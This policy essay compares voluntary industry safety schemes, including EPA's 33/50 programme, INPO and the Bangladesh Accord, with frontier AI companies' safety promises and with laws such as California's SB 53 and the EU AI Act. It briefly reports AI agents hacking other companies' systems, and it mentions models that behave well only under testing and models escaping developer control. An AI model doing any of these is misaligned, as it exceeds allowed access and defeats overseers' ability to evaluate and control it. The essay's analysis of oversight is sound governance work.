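In 1991 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) started a voluntary programme that asked companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals from 1988 levels by 33 percent by the end of 1992 and 50 percent by the end of 1995. To join, a company only had to write to the agency and promise some reduction. In return it received a certificate and public recognition. Companies faced no penalty for refusing to join or for dropping out later (Vidovic and Khanna 2011, *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick*).

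EPA (1999) reported in its final record that releases had fallen by 55 percent by 1995 and that the programme had reached its 50 percent target a year early. Only 13 percent of eligible companies joined, but they had produced more than 60 percent of the releases in 1988. Participants cut their releases by 64 percent, while other companies cut theirs by 40 percent. However, of the 779 companies whose pledges the agency could measure, 186 missed them, and as a group those 186 released slightly more in 1995 than in 1990.

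In *Challenges in Evaluating Voluntary Environmental Programs*, Harrison separated out the reductions that the programme could not have caused or probably did not cause. The table applies her method to EPA's figures to show how much of the 55 percent the programme may have caused.

| Part of the cut in releases, 1988 to 1995 | Million pounds | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Made before the programme began | 231 | 28% |
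| Made later by companies that did not join | 187 | 23% |
| Made by participants, at the same rate as companies that did not join | 266 | 32% |
| Made by participants beyond that rate | 139 | 17% |
| **Total (rounded)** | **824** | **100%** |

Only the 139 million pounds in the fourth row is a plausible effect of the programme. It equals 11 percent of releases in 1990, the year before the programme started. Harrison thinks the true effect was smaller, because companies that already planned large cuts had the most reason to sign up and take the credit. An international treaty to protect the ozone layer was also phasing out two of the 17 chemicals, and those two accounted for 27 percent of the cut after 1990. *Toxic Substances* (1994), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, gave a similar warning while the programme was still running.

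EPA recorded a 50 percent fall in releases between 1988 and 1995, even excluding the ozone-depleting chemicals. Between 1990 and 1995, releases of the 17 chemicals fell by 47 percent, compared with 25 percent for other chemicals in the inventory. But the agency had picked the 17 because they were a high priority, so companies may have had other reasons to cut them first. Some companies that did not join may also have cut their releases because they saw the programme as a sign of future rules, in which case Harrison's method underestimates the programme's effect.

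Statistical studies disagree too. Khanna and Damon (1999), in *EPA's voluntary 33/50 Program*, found that joining led chemical companies to cut their releases significantly between 1991 and 1993, and that the prospect of avoiding liability and regulatory costs encouraged them to join. Vidovic and Khanna (a different Khanna) found that, among 2,034 plants owned by participating companies, those that had made their own commitment cut their releases no more than those that had not. Bi and Khanna (2012), in *Reassessment of the Impact of the EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program*, also used plant-level data but found that participants cut their releases significantly faster.

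The disagreement may come from the choice of comparison. Vidovic and Khanna left out companies that had not joined, whereas an earlier version of Bi and Khanna's study included those companies' plants. If a company's promise led it to clean up all its plants, comparing those plants with one another would miss the effect. The programme probably reduced some releases, but by far less than the headline figure.

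### Peer inspection in nuclear power

In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission concluded that obeying the regulations was not enough, and that the industry should "set and police its own standards of excellence". The utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) the same year.

Every company licensed to build or run a commercial nuclear plant in the United States belongs to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which has 22 members. INPO sets standards above the legal minimum and sends teams to inspect each plant. The teams include people who run other companies' reactors, so they know where to look for problems. INPO describes its methods in a chapter of the *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, published in May 2026 by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal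 licensing authority. In 1991, INPO inspected each plant about every 17 months, according to GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991).

The inspectors brief the utility's chief executive, and INPO gives the plant a numerical grade. Chief executives see the grades at private meetings with their counterparts, but the public does not. The head of a badly run utility therefore has to face peers whose businesses it puts at risk. In slides on why INPO works, its former chief executive James Ellis lists the grades, tough language, industry pressure and insurance rates.

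A poor INPO evaluation can raise a member's insurance premium. The link between evaluations and insurance is strong partly because federal law makes nuclear plant owners share the cost of a major accident at any plant. Membership is legally voluntary, but Devanney, a blogger who is very critical of the NRC, argues that a plant outside INPO would find it almost impossible to get insurance.

INPO cannot fine a utility or close a reactor, but it also has the backing of the NRC, which can do both. The political scientist Joseph Rees, who studied INPO closely, called the NRC its "regulatory gorilla in the closet". King and Lenox, who cite him, report that INPO has twice passed its own assessment of a plant to the NRC, which then inspected the plant and in one case ordered a shutdown.

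INPO shows that a voluntary commitment can work even when the public can't see which companies are breaking it. Its inspection results go to other utilities, to insurers and occasionally to the regulator, all of whom can penalize a careless company. INPO argues that secrecy also makes plant staff more candid with its inspectors. That is plausible, but secrecy also means the public has to trust a body whose board consists mostly of the chief executives of the companies it inspects.

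American plants have improved greatly since 1979. The median plant is now available to produce more than 93 percent of its maximum output. Nobody can say how much of this is due to INPO, because every utility joined, leaving no comparison group. The NRC also became stricter after Three Mile Island, and safer plants earn more money. One INPO executive puts the cost of recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown at roughly $10 million. Self-interest and INPO's pressure both encouraged utilities to run safer plants, as self-interest and the ratings both encouraged carmakers to install automatic braking.

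### What happens when the regulator relies on the scheme

The NRC has sometimes reduced its own work because of INPO. In 1982 it cut back a type of special inspection on the grounds that INPO was doing something similar. In 1991 GAO found no evidence that the agency was still substituting INPO's evaluations for its own inspections. But in about 12 cases over two years, the NRC had decided not to publish a safety notice because INPO had already warned the utilities privately, so the public did not get the warning. GAO recommended that the NRC publish such notices anyway.

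Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, reported that the NRC planned to inspect plants less often, and that its chair, Ho Nieh, had cited the industry's strong safety culture to justify many of the agency's changes. This resembles NHTSA's decision to rely on the braking pledge, but the nuclear case has an added problem, since INPO's effectiveness depends partly on the threat of NRC action.

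INPO is also having trouble recruiting new companies. Of nine firms in a federal pilot programme for advanced reactors, only one had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers by April 2026, although another, Oklo, hoped to join that year. An adviser to a third, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit before the NRC had settled how it would oversee very small reactors. A start-up with no operating reactor has little to gain yet from advice on running one. But an accident at a start-up could turn the public against every nuclear company, so the established utilities have good reason to want start-ups inspected. Insurers may eventually require these inspections.

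After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, Claims Journal reported that the presidential commission investigating it might recommend a body like INPO for offshore drilling. Bill Reilly, the commission's co-chairman, said that any such body would supplement strong federal regulation.

### The Bangladesh Accord and the Alliance

In April 2013, the Rana Plaza building near Dhaka collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. Many shoppers held clothing brands responsible, although the brands did not own the factories in the building. Within months, two groups of companies had started programmes to inspect and repair the Bangladeshi factories that supplied them.

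The Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh was a five-year contract between brands, mostly European, and trade unions. Brands joined voluntarily, but those that signed were legally bound to help pay for independent inspections, make sure that their suppliers could afford the repairs, and stop buying from any factory that refused to make them. The Accord published the inspection results. If a brand broke the agreement, the unions could take it to arbitration and ask a national court to enforce the award.

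The unions used this power in 2016, when they brought cases against two brands at the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague. They alleged that the brands had not done enough to get their suppliers' factories repaired. Both brands settled, and one agreed to pay $2.3 million, mainly for repairs.

North American companies led by Walmart and Gap formed the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety instead, partly because some of them feared lawsuits under the Accord. The Alliance also inspected factories, published results and cut off suppliers that did not make repairs. But unions were not parties to it and had no right to take its members to arbitration.

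| | Accord | Alliance |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | More than 200 | Almost 30 |
| Factories covered | About 1,600 | About 700 |
| Required repairs completed, by its own count | About 85% by mid-2018 | 93% by the end of 2018 |
| Who could act against a company that broke its promise | Unions, through arbitration | The Alliance itself |

On these figures the company-led programme did at least as well as the binding contract, but the comparison is not fair. The Alliance's figure is from about half a year later. Many factories supplied members of both groups, so the Accord's inspectors and member companies contributed to some of the repairs that the Alliance counted. The percentages also count removing a lock from an exit the same as strengthening a column, and the expensive repairs tended to come last. Both programmes made factories much safer, and suppliers had a strong reason to cooperate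 with either because they would otherwise lose their customers.

The contract mattered more for the brands than for the factories. Under the Accord, unions could still bring a case against a brand that broke its promise in the fourth year, even if public interest or the threat of a rule had faded. This protection lasted only as long as the contract, and brands had to choose again whether to sign its successors in 2018 and 2021.

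### Ten schemes and six conditions

The table compares the voluntary schemes with the six conditions that economic theory suggests. "Threat" includes both a possible rule and any penalty from outside the company, such as losing insurance or an arbitration case.

No scheme in the table got good results from a reluctant industry without a strong threat. The braking pledge was backed by only a weak threat for most of its duration, but carmakers could meet it cheaply and use it to attract buyers. Nuclear utilities and clothing brands took on much more expensive duties and risked punishment if they neglected them. Responsible Care had neither a clear target nor a penalty. Near-complete membership did not ensure success, since European carmakers had it and still missed their CO2 target.

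| Scheme | Private benefit | Low cost | Measurable target | Outside visibility | Near-complete membership | Credible threat | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Braking pledge | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, but no audit | Yes | Weak for most of the period | Kept, on the combined count |
| Crash compatibility | Some | Moderate | Yes | Partly | Yes | Strong | Kept |
| Rear-seat reminders | Some | Yes | Yes, but not for performance | No figures by company | Yes | Weak | Unclear |
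| European CO2 | Some | No | Yes, for the whole group | Yes | Yes | Weak until about 2007 | Missed |
| Smog devices | Little | No | No | No | Yes | Weak | Alleged delay |
| Responsible Care | For accidents more than emissions | Companies chose | No | Emissions only, until 2005 | No, about a third of plants | Weak | Emissions fell no faster, accidents may have fallen |
| 33/50 | Good publicity | Companies chose | Yes, but optional for each company | Yes, by law | No, 13% of companies | Weak | Target met, mostly for other reasons |
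| INPO | Yes | No, but partly repaid | Yes, numerical grades | Only to peers, insurers and the NRC | Yes, except start-ups | Strong | Plants improved, INPO's share unknown |
| Bangladesh Accord | Protects reputation | No | Yes, a repair list for each factory | Yes | No | Strong, through arbitration | About 85% of repairs done |
| Bangladesh Alliance | Protects reputation | No | Yes, a repair list for each factory | Yes | No | Strong for factories, weaker for brands | 93% of repairs done |

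## What frontier AI companies have promised, and what they did

The leading developers of frontier AI have made three sets of joint safety promises to governments since 2023. As with the braking pledge, a company that breaks one of these promises faces no fine. But the carmakers promised to put AEB on 95 percent of their vehicles and reported the percentage every year. AI companies have mostly promised things that are hard to count, so outsiders have had to work out what the companies did.

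| | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | White House, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 16, including Apple, which joined in 2024 | 20, including four that joined later | 6 |
| Main promise | Eight commitments on testing, security and public trust | A published policy on severe risks | Four layers of controls and audits |
| Deadline | None | February 2025 | None at first, then 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 |
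| Who checks | Nobody | Nobody | An auditor that each company hires |
| What companies must make public | What their models can do and how they tested them | The policy itself | A roadmap, but no audit results |

### The eight commitments of 2023

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight promises to the Biden administration in July 2023. Eight more companies, including Nvidia and IBM, signed in September. Apple followed in July 2024, as the White House announced in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024).

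The companies promised to test their models by attacking them, a practice called red-teaming, and to share what they learned about dangers. They promised to protect their model weights, the numbers that training produces, because anyone who copies the weights has the model. They also promised to reward outsiders for reporting flaws. The other four promises were to mark AI-generated sound and images, report publicly on what their models could do, study risks to society, and use AI on problems such as cancer and climate change.

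In *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the White House called these promises "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations". NHTSA, by contrast, had treated the braking pledge as a reason not to write a rule. But Congress passed no binding AI obligations, and a later administration rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI. Nobody withdrew the companies' promises, which were meant to last until regulations on the same issues took effect.

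The wording gave companies a lot of leeway. The July version covered only models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and gave GPT-4 and Claude 2 as examples of that frontier. "Current" could mean July 2023, in which case the promises cover every leading model since then, or the day of a model's release, in which case a company that trailed the leader could release a new model that none of the promises covered. In September the White House changed the wording to cover any model more powerful than the company's own best, which mostly closed this gap.

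The promise to mark AI-generated content had a similar weakness. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) applied it to systems that a company introduced after developing a way to mark their output. A company that never finished developing one would not have had to mark anything, and it would not have been late, because there was no deadline.

Some commitments also called for outside oversight, but Fortune's *Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI agree to follow AI safety rules* (2023) noted that they did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

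### Thirty questions for sixteen companies

Two years later, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to find out whether the companies had done what they promised. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, they turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, using the commitments' own words. The promise to protect model weights, for example, became three questions about whether a company has cybersecurity practices for its weights, has a programme to detect threats from insiders, and limits access to the staff who need it.

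The researchers answered all 30 questions for each of the 16 companies, using documents the companies had published by the end of 2024. They searched by hand and with an AI search tool, and ignored press reports and leaks. A company scored 1 on a question if its documents showed that it had done what the question described, and 0 if they didn't or if the researchers found no relevant documents.

The average score was 53 percent, or about 16 of the 30 questions. OpenAI scored highest with 83 percent, equivalent to 25 questions. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, scored lowest with 13 percent, equivalent to 4. The six highest scores, all at least 60 percent, went to the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon.

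Companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average score of 17 percent. About 8 of the 48 answers (three for each of 16 companies) were yes. Eleven companies, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero. The other five, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, together earned about half of the 15 points available to them.

### Why a zero is not a broken promise

A company could have kept its promise on model weights and still scored zero, since only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, required it to publish anything. Describing how a company detects insider threats may also help an insider avoid detection, so withholding those details can be good security. A company may not have been free to publish on its own the information that companies shared with governments or with one another.

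Some companies scored zero because a commitment fit them poorly. All the signatories accepted the same eight commitments, but a few largely did not develop models and so had few model weights to protect. Other companies may have published evidence that they later took down or that the researchers didn't find. Jaguar Land Rover's zeros under the braking pledge were similar because they reflected a missing attestation.

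The scores can also be too generous. The researchers took the companies' own documents as evidence, so a company could earn a point for describing a programme that works badly. Some questions are easy to pass. For example, any large company could probably cite something to show that it "advances privacy". The scores also cannot show what the promises changed, because companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic were testing their models before they signed.

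The 53 percent therefore mainly measures what companies had shown the public. That is still useful to know, because a company faces few consequences for breaking a promise that outsiders can't check. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would show that a company had kept them, and that each company report on its actions, for example six months after signing. The carmakers' letters had both features in 2016. Writing an equally clear test for some AI risks would be harder, but a company could easily report how many people can access its model weights, or whether an outside team tested a model before release.

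### Who published a safety framework

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies from several countries signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a frontier safety framework, a policy on how it will assess and limit severe risks from its most capable models. The framework had to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable. If a company could not keep a model's risks below its thresholds, it promised not to develop or deploy the model. The frameworks were due by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025.

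This promise was easier to check than those of 2023, because anyone can see whether a company has published a document. Twelve companies had published one by the time the research organisation SaferAI studied them. They included Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and xAI, and smaller developers such as Cohere and G42. Mistral AI, Samsung and the Chinese company Zhipu had also signed in Seoul but were not among the twelve.

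Twelve out of twenty is a weak result for a task that requires no new technology and costs very little compared with training a model. A signatory without a framework could argue that it had no model powerful enough to need one. That argument is more convincing for some companies than for others, and the promise to publish made no exception for this.

### What a framework commits a company to

At its most precise, a framework sets two thresholds, one for how dangerous a model is and one for how well the safeguards have to work. Suppose a company tests its model with a set of expert questions about making a dangerous virus. Its framework could state that once the model answers 60 percent of them correctly, the company's filters must stop 99 of every 100 attempts to obtain such answers. If the filters stop only 95, the company pauses until they improve. Anyone who knew the two results could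 tell whether the company had kept its word. (The numbers are invented.)

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, found that real frameworks are much vaguer. For SaferAI, they scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. The median score was 18 percent. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent.

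The researchers also combined the best score that any company had achieved on each criterion. A company that adopted all of these best practices would score 54 percent. This answers the objection that the criteria are impossible to meet, because at least one company had already committed to each practice that counts towards the 54 percent.

| Part of risk management | Median score | Score with every best practice |
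|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing risks and setting limits | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance (who decides and who checks) | 20% | 75% |

Companies could improve most on governance, which also needs the least new science. AI companies can copy how banks and airlines appoint risk officers and run internal audits. Yet seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, and only Anthropic described in detail a role close to an executive in charge of risk.

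Setting risk limits is difficult partly for scientific reasons. Every company scored below 25 percent for defining how much risk it would accept. Most used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without giving a measurable condition. For the risk that people lose control of an AI system, companies typically described research they hoped to do instead of safeguards they would use. Most also scored near zero on looking for dangers nobody has thought of yet.

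### How far to trust the scores

SaferAI used its own demanding criteria, which follow a model of risk management from an earlier paper. That paper's lead author, Siméon Campos, also worked on this study. Another organisation might have weighted the criteria differently. Aviation and nuclear power have had decades to develop their methods, and Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in a field as young as AI risk management. They also acknowledge that scoring requires judgment, and they published their reasons for all 780 scores so that others can check them.

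The study's larger limitation is that it graded what the companies wrote. Stelling and colleagues compared the promises with an ideal, whereas Wang and colleagues compared them with the companies' actions, as far as public documents allowed. A company that scored 18 percent may therefore follow its framework more closely than one that scored 34 percent. The yearly production figures showed whether carmakers were keeping the braking pledge, but nobody has yet collected comparable evidence for the frameworks.

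Doing so would be difficult, because many of the frameworks leave the important decisions open. Most of the companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" about drastic steps like pausing development, and in many cases it isn't clear who makes the final decision. A company that has promised only to consider a pause can keep its promise without pausing. There are legitimate reasons for such wording, since nobody knows exactly what the next model will be able to do, and a rigid rule could force a company to stop over a danger that turns out to be minor. But the wording also means that outsiders can't predict what a company will do, or show afterwards that it broke its commitment.

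### Promises that companies can rewrite

Each company writes its own framework and can change it at any time. Stelling and colleagues found that some revisions made commitments less specific or weaker without a clear justification. The companies did not always publish a list of changes with their reasons, so readers sometimes have to compare the old and new versions line by line to see what changed.

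Some revisions are reasonable. A company may learn that a test measures the wrong thing or that a promised safeguard doesn't work, and a framework that nobody ever corrected would soon be useless. But outsiders may not be able to tell a sensible correction from a retreat under commercial pressure, and a company has the strongest reason to loosen a rule when that rule is about to delay a product.

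The carmakers had less freedom to change their commitments. All twenty had committed to the same 95 percent target, and NHTSA kept their letters in a public docket. If General Motors had lowered its target to 80 percent in 2021, when it was at 58 percent, everyone would have seen that it was giving up. An AI company that is falling short of its framework can publish a new version and comply with that instead.

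Several companies also measure risk relative to their competitors. OpenAI's 2025 framework allows it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The company reasons that its own caution does little good if the danger already exists elsewhere. But if every framework had such a clause, one careless company could free all the others from their promises. Under the braking pledge, by contrast, nineteen carmakers would still have been committed to putting AEB on 95 percent of their vehicles even if the twentieth broke its promise.

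California and the European Union now use the frameworks in their laws. This may make careless wording riskier for companies and may also give them a reason to promise less.

### The White House accord of 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed a two-page document titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The administration calls it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explained in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* that "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general.

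The companies were under pressure. OpenAI and Anthropic had reported that their AI agents hacked into other companies' systems. That month, 73 percent of respondents to a Reuters/Ipsos poll worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. The sixth signatory was Elon Musk, whose company most reports at the time called xAI. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development* called it SpaceXAI, and the White House listed SpaceX when it announced the accord's deadlines in December. These are almost certainly the same signatory, since there were six companies each time and the other five were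 the same.

Microsoft and Amazon, which signed in 2023 and have frontier safety frameworks, are not among the six. Apple and the eight other companies that made the 2023 commitments aren't either, though several of those don't build frontier models. No Chinese developer signed.

### Four layers of control

Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes the four commitments at length. First, each company will monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. The areas covered include cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. Each company must also make sure that its models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". Second, an internal team will check that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems. Third, an independent outside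 auditor or evaluator will check the same things. Fourth, an independent board committee will receive all of their reports and make sure the company acts on them.

This is a more serious structure than the one companies accepted in 2023. It gives particular people a duty to look for problems, and a board that has received a bad report can't easily claim later that it didn't know. It also deals with the weakness SaferAI had found in most frameworks, which was that no one independent checked safety decisions.

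However, the auditor assesses only whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what they are intended to do. A company could therefore pass with a weak filter that works as designed and fail with an ambitious one that falls slightly short. The outside auditors of the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme had the same problem, and their certificates had no discernible effect on emissions.

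The auditor also reports to the company's board. None of the four commitments requires a company to publish the findings or send them to the government. INPO also keeps its nuclear plant inspections from the public, but rival utilities and insurers learn the results and can act on them. An AI company's board can dismiss its managers, but it answers to shareholders who gain from a quick release.

The accord has no penalties. Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House had announced no way to enforce it. Trump called the accord "morally binding". When asked about models used for harm, he said the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA could step in. He did not mention the Federal Trade Commission, which can enforce the carmakers' privacy principles.

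*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards. They also accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, but committed to them whether or not that happened. A federal law is unlikely for now. Trump opposes one, and Duball described Congress as being at an impasse.

Zuckerberg told reporters that the accord was a start, not the only thing the companies would ever do. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) considered it in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation, but one that left other questions unanswered. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) was less impressed and summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism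 and police yourselves." Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks.

### The first deadlines

The companies had signed without agreeing on any dates. The White House's AI task force formally adopted its charter in October (Gold 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). On 3 December it met the six companies, and the White House published five commitments with deadlines. The first two columns of the table are based on Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

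| Deadline | Commitment | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | How large the team is and whether it can delay a release |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | When the auditor has to finish, and who sees the result |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | When the controls themselves have to work |
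| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place | How strict the minimum is |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim for a first meeting at which independent directors check whether the company is complying | Whether the meeting takes place |

The dates are a clear improvement, because they make it possible to check by the new year whether a company has hired an auditor. None of the five deadlines had passed when the White House announced them, so the companies have no record under the accord yet. Most should be able to meet the December dates easily, because large companies already have safety teams and signing a contract with an auditor takes much less work than passing an audit.

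The last commitment is the weakest. Under the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, each company will "aim to" have its board committee meet, so a company that tries and fails has still kept the commitment.

The deadlines are also in an odd order. Companies will hire their auditors a month before they need to have any minimum standards, so the auditors may have little to audit against at first. The board committees are supposed to review compliance by the day the standards are due. If they meet in January, they can confirm that the standards exist but can hardly tell whether anyone follows them. Later meetings could check that, but the companies have not yet set a date for a second one.

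The braking pledge set a precise final target, but its weakness was that companies had no interim targets for six years. The accord has early steps but no final target, so a company could complete all five steps and have an auditor, a roadmap and a board committee without anyone outside it knowing whether its models had become safer.

### Promises that one company makes alone

Anthropic went further than the accord in November 2026. In the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei announced that the company had delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. No incident had prompted the delay, and smaller-scale research continued. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research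 on making models more capable.

The 14-day wait gives safety researchers time to look for problems in a new model before its developer uses it to help build the next one. Without the wait, the developer might rely on the model before anyone has studied it properly. Two weeks may be enough to find a crude fault, but a model that behaves well only when it is being tested could take much longer to expose.

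Some of these promises are easier for outsiders to check than others. Everyone would notice if Anthropic released a new frontier model to the general public now, though only the company can judge when its filters are good enough to end the pause. Outsiders can't easily tell when a training run starts, or what Anthropic's researchers do with a model in its first 14 days. The 14-day rule is as exact as anything in the braking pledge, but for now the public has to take the company's word that it is following the rule.

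Waiting alone also gives Anthropic's rivals time to catch up, and Anthropic gets little in return apart from a better reputation and perhaps a safer model. That probably explains why its wait is so short. In the same essay, Amodei proposed a law that would make every frontier developer wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. That is at least four times as long as Anthropic is willing to wait alone.

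A pause by one company may also do little to slow the field. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The estimate depends on uncertain assumptions about how fast other developers are moving, but a small effect is plausible because those developers keep working and Anthropic continues its own smaller experiments. The delay may still make Anthropic's next model safer, a benefit the forecast does not measure.

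## Binding rules for frontier AI, and how they use the companies' promises

Since 1 January 2026, California's SB 53 has required the largest developers of frontier AI to publish a safety framework and follow it, so a developer that breaks its own framework may also be breaking the law. The European Union has imposed binding duties on developers of the most capable models since August 2025 and has been able to fine them since August 2026. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Congress has not passed a comparable law.

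### What SB 53 makes a company do

California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025). He signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. Lawmakers noted in *SB 53* (California Legislature, 2025) that the major developers had already begun publishing frameworks voluntarily but that not all of them reported enough, so they made publishing them compulsory.

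The main duties fall on "large frontier developers", companies that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and whose corporate group had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The law covers catastrophic risk, the danger that a model helps to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must give expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape the control of its developer or user.

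Each large developer must publish a framework that covers ten subjects, including the thresholds it uses to recognise a dangerous model, its safeguards, its use of outside evaluators, the security of unreleased model weights, and the risks from models it uses internally. It must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. This requirement addresses the unexplained revisions that SaferAI's researchers had found. With each new model, the developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the part outside evaluators played. It may black out trade secrets and security details if it describes what it removed and why.

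Other information goes only to the state. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, the company sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The company must also report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The public can't obtain these reports through a records request. From 2027 the office will publish a yearly summary without company names.

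The company must then do what its framework says. It also must not make a materially misleading statement about how it follows the framework or manages catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. Only the attorney general can sue, and the penalty is up to $1 million per violation, depending on how serious the violation is.

Every company with this duty has revenue above $500 million, so one maximum penalty is less than 0.2 percent of its annual revenue. SB 53 also gives nobody the power to stop a release, whereas NHTSA can order a recall. A company tempted to break its framework probably has more to fear from the publicity of a lawsuit than from the fine.

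SB 53 does not require an audit, so the attorney general depends heavily on companies' reports and employees' disclosures to learn of violations. The law protects staff who work on critical safety risks if they report a serious danger or a violation to the authorities, and large developers must give them an anonymous internal reporting channel. Other employees have only the state's general whistleblower protections.

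### The company writes its own obligation

Suppose two companies release models whose filters stop 95 of every 100 attempts to get instructions for making a virus. The first had promised in its framework not to release such a model until the filters stopped 99. The second had promised to apply the safeguards it considered appropriate. The first company has broken California law, but the second probably has not, although its model is just as dangerous.

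Binding rules that hold AI companies to their own promises work as if each carmaker had written its own braking test in 2016 and the state had fined only those that failed their own tests. A precise promise now carries a legal risk that a vague one does not, so a cautious lawyer might advise a company to replace the numbers in its promises with vaguer wording.

SB 53 limits this freedom a little. A company can't leave out any of the ten subjects, and it must publicly justify a weaker version. The ban on misleading statements also covers statements made outside the framework. If a company falsely claimed that the controls it promised under the 2026 White House accord were protecting the public from catastrophic risks, California might be able to sue over the claim, even though the accord has no penalties. But the law only requires a company to describe how it "approaches" each subject, and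 it sets no minimum level of safety for any of them.

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) supports this design, calling mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. That argument is convincing for tests of dangerous capabilities, which go out of date quickly, but less so for internal audits and risk officers, which most of the frameworks neglected. California could have set detailed requirements for audits and risk officers without predicting anything about the next model.

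### The European Union's duties and its code

The EU's AI Act imposes a duty to control risk, and a company's own framework is one way to fulfil it. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, has this risk. Developers of these models must test them, including by attacking them, reduce the systemic risks they find, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) lists the risks as cybersecurity, harmful manipulation, loss of human control and threats to fundamental rights. Developers of less powerful general-purpose models have lighter duties, mainly to document the model, adopt a copyright policy and summarise the training data.

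The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out in more detail how a developer can meet these duties. Signing it is voluntary. Signatories can use the code to show that they comply, and companies that don't sign must still meet the duties and show it some other way. The chapter on safety and security commits signatories to write a framework much like the ones companies promised in Seoul and give it to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them. A vague framework is riskier in Europe than in California because the AI Office can decide that it does not satisfy the act.

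Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused, though the act binds it all the same. (The more than 180 organisations in some news reports signed a different code, on labelling AI-generated content.)

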